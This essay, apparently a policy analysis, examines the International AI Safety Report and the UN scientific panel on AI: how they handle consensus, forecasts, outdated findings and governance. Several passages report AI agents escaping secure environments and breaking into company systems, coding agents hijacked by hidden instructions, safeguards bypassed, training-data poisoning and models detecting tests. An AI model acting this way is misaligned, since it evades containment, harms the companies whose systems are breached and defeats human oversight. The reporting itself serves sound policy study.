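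He wrote the paper before the UN created its scientific panel. He explains in a footnote that he leaves the panel out because its function was still unclear and President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 had put its role in doubt.

Bommasani suggests giving the job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He does not want the International AI Safety Report to take it on, since producing the report already occupies more than a hundred people for many months. He suggests some low-cost trials, including a standing working group and public debates, with surveys of researchers' views before and after. These would start with technical questions that delay regulation, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to require and whether laws should single out models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

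The report's treatment of loss of control supports his diagnosis. This means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible. They explain that the two sides disagree about how capable AI will become, whether it will tend to act harmfully, and how people will deploy it. They cite six works for the first view and four for the second, but these counts don't show how many experts hold each view, so a minister can't tell from the text whether experts split evenly or one side is a small minority.

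On less divisive questions, the report comes closer to consensus than Bommasani allows. For example, it states that AI systems could not yet escape human control. Contributors to the 2026 edition included both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of catastrophe, and the sceptic Sayash Kapoor. A statement that both camps can accept is a modest consensus, even if nobody set out to produce one. Bommasani himself cites another example, from the 2025 edition. Experts had broadly agreed to judge the danger of openly releasing a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing technology already poses, though they disagreed about how large that risk was.

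Contributing to the report does not commit anyone to agreeing with it. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual writer or adviser.

Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that opponents can still agree on what to measure. This seems right for questions such as which tests to trust. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where the relevant experts include virologists who don't attend AI conferences. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

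### Forecasts and scenarios to 2030

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added four scenarios from the OECD and numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. They hoped these would help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

#### The forecasts

One set of forecasts comes from the institute's recurring survey of experts. The institute asked them about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which the best AI models scored under 2% in 2024 and about 25% in 2025. They saw a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. They also expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, and self-driving vehicles to still be in limited use that year.

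Bengio and colleagues do not say how many experts these figures come from. They also apply the mathematics forecast to "undergraduate-level" problems, but they divide FrontierMath's problems only into International Mathematical Olympiad level, graduate level and research level. Readers therefore can't be sure which problems the experts had in mind.

The other set concerns whether AI could speed up its own development. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran this pilot survey with the institute. They questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. Participants estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then made further estimates, assuming that AI models had achieved certain test results.

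The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. Bengio and colleagues attribute the 18% only to "forecasters", but it must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts were already at 20%. They call the survey a pilot but don't give the number of participants. With eight people, one or two changing their minds could noticeably shift the median.

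#### The forecasts against events

By December 2026 the mathematics forecast looked much too cautious. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Although this count is not a FrontierMath score, AI that can solve famous open problems should do well on FrontierMath, whose problems mathematicians had already solved. The experts gave a 50% chance of a score higher than their forecast, so one bad miss does not show that they were poor forecasters, though it suggests they had not imagined how much higher the score could be.

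The acceleration forecast is still unresolved, although the superforecasters' 8% already looks low. In its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The pilot survey question was about progress three times as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate can't resolve the forecast because it uses a different baseline and covers only one company.

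Bengio and colleagues also extrapolated a trend they had chosen themselves. In 2025, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and the length of these tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, agents would manage tasks of about two hours by the end of 2026 and tasks of several days by 2030. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described using Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. One supervised success doesn't establish an 80% success rate, and a translation is easier to check than most programming, but this project would take a person far longer than two hours.

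The forecasts for electricity and self-driving vehicles concern 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

#### The OECD scenarios

The OECD drew on experts and published evidence to describe four ways AI might develop by 2030. It compared each with the history of another technology.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Main cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Current methods reach their limits, or investment falls | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
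| Progress slows | Useful assistants that cannot reliably learn new skills | Gains continue, but investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long digital tasks under broad direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and methods improve | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and revise their own plans | Breakthroughs in methods, and AI that helps to develop AI | The cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

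The OECD gave the scenarios no probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report little expert agreement on which is most likely.

Less than a year later, the scenarios no longer looked equally plausible. AI had already passed the level that the stalling scenario describes for 2030, although progress could still stop at a higher level. The best evidence on the upper scenarios comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This puts AI between the OECD's "expert collaborators" and its "human-level remote workers", about four years early.

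However, AI models still show the unreliability described in the lower scenarios. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer a question and slight variations of it correctly every time.

Scenarios without probabilities are useful for checking whether a plan would hold up in several futures, but less useful for deciding how much to spend on each one. A minister who treated the four scenarios as equally likely would have put as much effort into preparing for a standstill as for an acceleration. Even a rough ranking by likelihood would have helped, provided the OECD revised it during the year.

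### Whether to put numbers on severe harm

Bengio and colleagues define a risk by both its probability and its severity, but they give no probability in their section on loss of control. They call the likelihood uncertain and the severity potentially extreme, so the section describes only half of the risk as they define it.

There is a good case for giving a number, because ministers have to compare loss of control with pandemics, floods and other dangers that compete for the same money, and officials who compile risk registers have to score it somehow. If the report refers only to "some experts" and "others", readers will make their own estimates. One minister may assume a chance of 1% and another 30%, and both will think their estimate reflects the science. Numbers also make forecasters accountable. If the experts had not given a figure, readers could not see that the FrontierMath forecast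 was too cautious.

The case against giving a number is that nobody has a sound way to produce one. No AI system has caused a disaster of this kind, so there is no past rate to start from. Experts also disagree about whether AI will ever have the necessary capabilities. The two groups in METR's pilot gave estimates that differed by a factor of two and a half even on the much narrower question of how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or two, and they may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

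Numbers also get repeated without their caveats. The 2026 edition left out the size of METR's pilot, and its executive summary didn't mention that the uplift studies conflicted. A statement that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would soon appear in headlines, probably without mention that eight people had answered the question.

Bommasani relays another criticism from climate science, that IPCC authors find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, so their reports may play down more extreme possibilities. This problem could be worse for AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If the report's writers had to settle on one probability for loss of control, they would probably choose a middle value that few of them believed, or leave the subject out.

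These objections are strong against a single agreed figure. They are much weaker against publishing the spread of opinion, with the exact question, the number of people in each group and the full range of their answers. A minister who saw that half the experts answered below 1% and a quarter above 20% would understand the disagreement far better than one who read that opinion "varies greatly". (These percentages are invented, since the report contains no such survey.)

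The writers could also ask more often about events that would come before a disaster, and about what would change experts' minds. METR's pilot asked the second kind of question. The superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a rapid acceleration from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI had outperformed people on month-long research projects. Whether or not those estimates were good, the difference between them gives governments a specific test result to watch for.

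## How quickly the findings go out of date

The International AI Safety Report's descriptions of the present can go out of date, as well as its forecasts. Its newest evidence is about two months old at publication, and governments then rely on the same text for about a year.

### The delay in each edition

The dates below cover the two full editions. For the 2025 edition, Bengio recorded the exact day on which the writing stopped.

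| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence ends | 5 December 2024 | 30 November 2025 |
| Publication | Late January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Delay before publication | About eight weeks | About nine weeks |
| Next full edition | 3 February 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| Age of the newest evidence by then | 14 months | 12 months |

Nine weeks is quick for a document of this size, but some of the evidence was already much older. For example, Bengio and colleagues took their 2026 chart of where people use AI agents from a December 2024 survey of 67 agents.

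Findings can go out of date even in the short time between writing and publication. In December 2024, after the team had finished writing the 2025 edition, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. It did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning, including one that many experts, Bengio among them, had thought out of reach. Bengio added a two-page note to the front of the edition, telling readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments.

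The 2026 edition has no such note, though one would have been useful. On 29 January 2026, five days before the edition came out, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, using a test set with more long tasks. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The same delay also leaves a report further behind when progress speeds up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the central figure held for the whole industry, a report with year-old evidence would now miss as much progress as one with two-year-old evidence used to.

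### Three findings checked against later evidence

The 2026 edition makes many statements about what AI can do "now". These three concern subjects ministers care about, and they have aged very differently.

| Statement in the 2026 edition | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents can "reliably complete" some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour | Overtaken |
| On loss of control: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | Disputed |
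| Early evidence shows "no effect on overall employment" | Holds, on limited evidence |

#### Half-hour coding tasks

The half-hour figure comes from METR's "time horizon" tests, which are described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has an AI agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

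The length of task that an AI system is reported to manage depends heavily on the success rate used. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5 at 25 minutes for an 80% success rate and 2 hours 17 minutes for 50%. In October 2025, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) used the 50% rate and reported that the best agents could manage tasks of over two hours. Four months later, the list of key developments at the front of the 2026 edition gave half an hour, using the 80% rate without stating it. A reader comparing the two could easily have concluded that AI had got worse.

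The figure was out of date less than three weeks after publication. By 21 February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes at an 80% success rate and 14 hours 30 minutes at 50%. METR then began to run out of sufficiently hard tasks, and it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

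METR's next update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...".

Bengio and colleagues also warned that AI performance was "jagged", meaning that models fail at some simple tasks but succeed at hard ones. That warning has held up much better than the number. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

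#### Loss of control

No single test could confirm or refute the statement on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities, including deception, evading oversight and self-replication, but say experts disagree about which combination or level would be enough. They also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

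*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at two developers reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into companies' systems. This did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but the agents had acted on their own and got past barriers meant to contain them, and both abilities are on the list. In September, the UN claimed in a press release headline that key risk factors for loss of control "came together in 2026".

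The narrow statement probably still holds, but a minister who took it to mean that developers could keep their agents inside a test environment would have been wrong within six months. The executive summary makes this misreading easy because it mentions only capabilities. The full text also includes AI systems' tendencies and how people deploy them, and the summer's events are at least as relevant to those two factors as to capabilities.

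#### Employment

The employment finding has held up best, partly because evidence on jobs accumulates slowly. Employers take time to reorganise work around a new tool, and researchers then have to separate AI's effect on hiring from that of interest rates, trade and other factors.

The February wording, "no effect", was slightly too strong from the start. Bengio and colleagues' first Key Update had cited studies that found "no discernible aggregate impact" on employment or wages, but a study that fails to detect an effect has not shown that there is none.

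Nobody has since established that AI has changed total employment. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that signatories of an open letter in July 2026 called for action on possible near-term economic disruption. The letter is evidence of their expectations rather than of actual job losses.

Total employment is also a poor early warning, because it may not change if publishers hire fewer young writers while hospitals hire more nurses. Bengio and colleagues reported signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Officials should probably watch demand for these workers more closely than total employment.

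### The Key Updates of 2025

Bengio's team had recognised the problem of delay before the 2026 edition. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl pointed out that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were new in January 2025 and in everyday use by October. They added that people soon stop noticing such advances, which makes it hard to judge accurately how fast AI is improving. Their solution was to publish Key Updates, short reports on particular subjects, between the full editions.

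The first update, about a tenth as long as the 2026 edition, described advances in AI capabilities and what they meant for biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs and human oversight. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered ways of managing the risks. It reported that attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time, and that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks, more than double the number a year earlier.

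The comparison below takes publication dates from PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and contributor lists from the documents themselves.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Writers, including lead writers | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Comments from the Expert Advisory Panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
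| Companies listed as reviewers | None | None | 18 |
| Civil society groups listed as reviewers | None | None | 30 |
| Other people thanked for comments | 5 | 3 | About 70 |

The countries' nominees commented on the updates, but companies and civil society groups apparently did not. The one piece of contrary evidence is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which names four Australian organisations as contributors to that update. The department's page on the 2026 edition names the same four, so the department may have reused the list.

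No third update seems to have followed in 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described the November document as the second of two when it revised its page on 1 June. The first update came out less than nine months after the 2025 edition, and a similar interval would have put the next one in October 2026. That update could have corrected the half-hour figure and explained how much the summer's incidents showed about loss of control. Without it, governments had no new assessment from Bengio's team in a year when AI was changing faster than in 2025.

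### Speed against review

The first Key Update does not seem to have been much quicker to produce than a full edition. Its main test results run to August 2025, so they were already about two months old when it came out in mid-October. Its main advantage was that readers did not have to wait until February.

Publishing more often does more to keep a report's evidence current than shortening the delay before publication. If a report comes out once a year, two months after its evidence cutoff, its newest evidence is between 2 and 14 months old until the next edition, or 8 months on average. Halving the delay would reduce the average to 7 months, while publishing every three months with the same two-month delay would reduce it to 3.5 months.

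When reports are published more often, fewer people can check each one, since it would be hard to ask 48 companies and civil society groups for comments four times a year. Outside reviewers can catch errors, and governments may be more willing to trust a text that their own nominees and a wide range of other organisations have read.

However, more review does not guarantee more accurate wording. Both the first update and the 2026 edition describe a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a large body of software. In the update, which lists far fewer reviewers, Bengio and colleagues explained that these vulnerabilities were "synthetic", meaning that the organisers had planted them. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, they instead wrote of "vulnerabilities present in real software". A reader would naturally take these to be flaws that programmers had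 left by accident, which may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

A better argument for waiting is that early measurements often change. METR's figure for the same GPT-5 model rose by 55% because METR had changed the tasks and the software it used to run them. Estimates can also be very imprecise. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. A team that immediately published every new figure would sometimes have to retract what it had just told ministers.

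Faster publication would also not reveal evidence that developers keep private. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but Bengio's team could not check them against the redacted evidence.

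### Which findings last

Findings about AI capabilities go out of date fastest, especially statements about what AI cannot do. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list five kinds of task that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform. One was solving mathematics and science problems that require new insight, but within the year AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Another was carrying out projects of several days independently. Claude's translation of the Bun program, though supervised, casts doubt on that limit. The other three limits, which concern false statements, household robotics and less common languages, may last longer, but it would be unwise to rely on them lasting.

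Explanations of how things work last longer. In the note on o3, Bengio suggested that giving models more computing power for each problem could bring further advances. A year later, this was one of the main explanations for progress in the 2026 edition, while o3's own scores were of little interest. The second Key Update cited research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. Some of the research suggests that this number depends little on the model's size, so the finding could remain useful for future models. It will also remain true that developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, because this does not depend on how capable the model is.

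Gaps in the evidence also tend to persist, because closing them requires collecting data. In both 2025 and 2026, Bengio's team reported that pre-release tests were a poor guide to how AI performs in real use. A government's decision in early 2025 to pay for better tests would still have been right at the end of 2026.

This suggests treating the two kinds of finding differently. The annual edition could concentrate on mechanisms and gaps, which benefit most from careful review. The secretariat could publish the main capability figures on a web page and update them monthly, with the model, date and success rate for each. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody maintains a comprehensive, continuously updated summary of AI capabilities, and they call their report a static snapshot. The choice of measurements could be contentious, but the panel could agree on the list once a year, and the monthly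 work would then be mostly clerical.

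## How the United Nations scientific panel works

Governments appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but have no vote on what the members write. The panel's preliminary report (2026), published in July after about three months' work, covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks. It also covers all the subjects that Bengio's team dropped from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report except copyright, which it mentions only in passing.

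### The mandate

The UN General Assembly set the panel's mandate in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Member states had agreed to create a panel a year earlier, and Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiation over its terms. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University called the negotiation "arduous" in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*.

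The resolution gives the panel these tasks and powers:

- It must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The report should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can inform decisions but not recommend them.
- It can publish thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary.
- It can set up working groups and informally consult outside experts.
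- Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.
- It must present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created.

The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it covers a terrorist group's use of AI to make a biological weapon but not an army's.

The resolution provides no new budget, so the UN must support the panel from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public.

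The resolution also sets no rules of procedure, such as how members should settle disagreements or who should review drafts. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write their own rules and then apply them. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

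### Choosing the members

The selection of members took about five months. The Secretary-General held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. He then recommended 40 people for the 40 places, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. Members serve for three years.

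In choosing members, the Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply. The panel has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members, and eight members come from African countries. By contrast, nearly all the writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report work in North America or Europe.

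Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not bar anyone for a conflict of interest or require the UN to publish the disclosures. Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a large US technology company.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a stricter rule. It would have barred anyone with direct or significant indirect ties to industry or government from the main expert committee, but allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The panel could then have drawn on companies' knowledge without giving their employees a say in the final wording.

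Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This is a weak protection against commercial bias, because employees usually know what would embarrass their employer without being told.

### The Preliminary Report of July 2026

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Members then met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three staff from UN University helped with drafting and editing and answered to the panel on content. In its account of the process, the panel mentions no outside review of the draft and describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts.

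The text shows signs of haste. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945", without naming a country. The body of the report gives roughly 60% for the United States, starting from 1940. The main text also presents 1.2% a year as economists' median forecast of AI's contribution to US productivity growth by 2030, while a footnote describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth. An outside reviewer would probably have caught both errors. The second is more serious, because a finance minister could easily use the figure.

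#### Main findings

The panel divided its detailed findings into seven domains.

| Domain | A main finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Methods of testing and governing AI are not keeping pace with AI agents |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Purpose-built tools bring measurable gains where local services and trained staff already exist |
| Economic implications | AI raises productivity on well-defined tasks, but nobody knows whether this will add up to faster growth, or who would benefit |
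| Security, systems and environment | Attackers hijacked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims generated by AI persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People widely use chatbots for mental health support, well ahead of the evidence on safety |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few measure whether they work |

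The panel gives far more attention to inequality between countries than the International AI Safety Report does. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. AI works poorly in most of the world's 7,000 or more languages, sometimes dangerously so. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

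The panel also looks at what makes AI useful. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice mathematics problems than those without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring system reduced this harm. An education minister could use this finding, but it would have no obvious place in a report about emerging risks.

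Some of the panel's inferences are weaker. For example, it cites a US study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the US figure covers only one age group, so the difference could come partly from what the researchers measured.

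The panel also reported FrontierMath scores higher than those forecast in the International AI Safety Report. By spring 2026, AI had scored 88% on the test's first three difficulty levels, whereas experts had expected 75% by 2030.

#### How the report states confidence

The panel does not define terms for likelihood or confidence, as the IPCC does. It describes the whole text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably should read "unanimous". The panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement, but it does not record who disagreed with a finding or why.

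The panel's report ends with a list of seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, its effect on economic growth, and whether governance instruments work. For growth, the panel gives the range of published estimates, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if AI automated everything. The list is probably a good starting point for officials planning research budgets.

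Because the panel has no rating scale, its entry on biological and chemical weapons is hard to compare with earlier work. The panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for bioengineered agents, though the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It cites no study there. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had called the evidence of real-world help to novices "mixed". Stronger studies may have appeared in between, but a reader cannot tell whether the evidence changed or only the wording.

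Fournier-Tombs had urged the panel to choose a method it could repeat every year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether policies were reducing the risks. The preliminary report does not score or rank risks, so next year's report will have no baseline for comparison.

#### From Geneva to New York

The panel had to finish its report before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where it was due to present the findings to governments. It released the report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened, which left officials less than a week to read it and brief their ministers. More than 30 panel members planned to attend the Dialogue, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, although the report criticises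 the neglect of other languages.

The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. The panel calls that report its first comprehensive one. The Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These understandings will feed into a review later in 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues on its present terms.

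The panel will publish its first full report a few months before governments consider its future. This timing gives them some influence even though they don't vote on the text, because panel members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to offend too many governments.

Between annual reports, the panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The UN released the first brief on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". It was about the break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

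### The two reports compared

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and impacts of non-military AI, mainly general-purpose |
| Authors | 33 writers, whom the Chair has the final say in choosing | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Time to produce | About a year | About three months |
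| Length before references | 156 pages | 46 pages |
| References | 1,451 | 386 |
| Governments' role in the text | Nominees comment on drafts | None |
| Final say on wording | The Chair, under the 2024 rules | The panel as a whole |
| Companies' role | 18 reviewed drafts | Four members work for large US technology companies |
| Main support office | UK AI Security Institute | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

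The International AI Safety Report is the better guide to the risks of the most capable models. It examines these risks at much greater length, marks most sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and goes through two rounds of outside review. The UN report does not mark sources this way, and its two-page case study of AI's ability to find software flaws relies heavily on announcements by Anthropic, the company whose model it describes.

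The UN panel has a stronger claim than the UK-backed report to speak to every country. Its report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. All of them belong to the Assembly that created the panel, but only countries among the thirty or so that supported the UK-backed report had a nominee on it. Creating the panel does not commit governments to its findings, and the UN report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

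#### Bengio's two roles

Bengio knows both projects well, which helps. He had already led three editions of the International AI Safety Report when the UN panel had to produce its first report in three months, and he can steer the two teams away from repeating each other's work. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) had recommended shared experts as one way to coordinate two such reports. Bengio has less power at the UN, where he is one of two co-chairs, than as sole Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

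Their shared leadership is one reason to discount agreement between the two reports. Another is that the UN report cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, so the panel did not reach those points independently.

Pouget and colleagues also warned that close ties could let problems in one process spread to the other. If a government considered Bengio biased, it would have a reason to dismiss both reports. The panel could reduce these risks by choosing members who had no role in the other report to lead its work on loss of control, and by stating which of its findings rely on that report.

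### How much say governments should have

The IPCC is the main model for government involvement. Governments help set its questions and comment on drafts, but scientists write the full assessment. Delegates from 195 member states then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

This procedure gains political commitment because a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. Pouget and colleagues write that countries build the findings directly into national and international policy. Officials also learn about the subject and get to know each other while they argue over the wording.

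The main drawback is time, since each IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. An AI report published on that schedule in 2026 would have begun between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Delegates can also weaken findings that their governments dislike. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

They nevertheless wanted the UN to follow this model. Their Carnegie Endowment plan left the fast annual report on advanced AI to independent scientists, so the UN could take several years to write its own. They warned against a purely scientist-led UN report, which they thought could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

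The General Assembly created something close to what they had warned against. An early draft of the resolution, from March 2025, proposed two bodies, an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the Assembly and an expert committee of 20. Morse and colleagues proposed replacing the advisory committee with a council of 40 member states, any of which could add a footnote of dissent to the report. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on its administration and governance, and to play a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The final resolution kept a single body of experts and limited the role of governments to making appointments and taking part in the twice-yearly discussions.

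I expect the panel's independence to be worth more than formal government approval for most of what it writes. Sentences about what AI can do would be out of date before delegates finished negotiating them. The IPCC also works by consensus, and if the panel did the same, a government that opposes it altogether, as the United States does, could hold up the text.

Pouget and colleagues were right that a second annual report by scientists adds less than a different kind of process would. The UN could still get some of the benefit by asking governments to approve a short list of findings that change slowly, such as the fact that a downloaded model can't be recalled. Governments might take a year to agree on ten of these findings, but they would still be true by then.

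### The critics

#### The case against any IPCC for AI

Some critics opposed the idea before the UN had set anything up. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* soon after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The institute relayed complaints that the IPCC exaggerates risks, pushes scientists towards the consensus view, and lets governments fill author teams with ideological allies. It also feared that an AI panel might come to approve new models before companies could sell them.

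The resolution addresses some of these criticisms. It gives the panel no power to approve anything, and its limit of two members per nationality makes it hard for any one government to pack the panel. The charge of pessimism is harder to judge, since critics accuse the IPCC of being both too pessimistic and too optimistic. The panel's report discusses benefits at length, although Ressa was much gloomier than the text when she said at its release that the risks to "our species" are too high. The worry about conformity is more serious, because readers of a report that records no dissent cannot check whether members felt free to disagree.

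#### Duplication and neutrality

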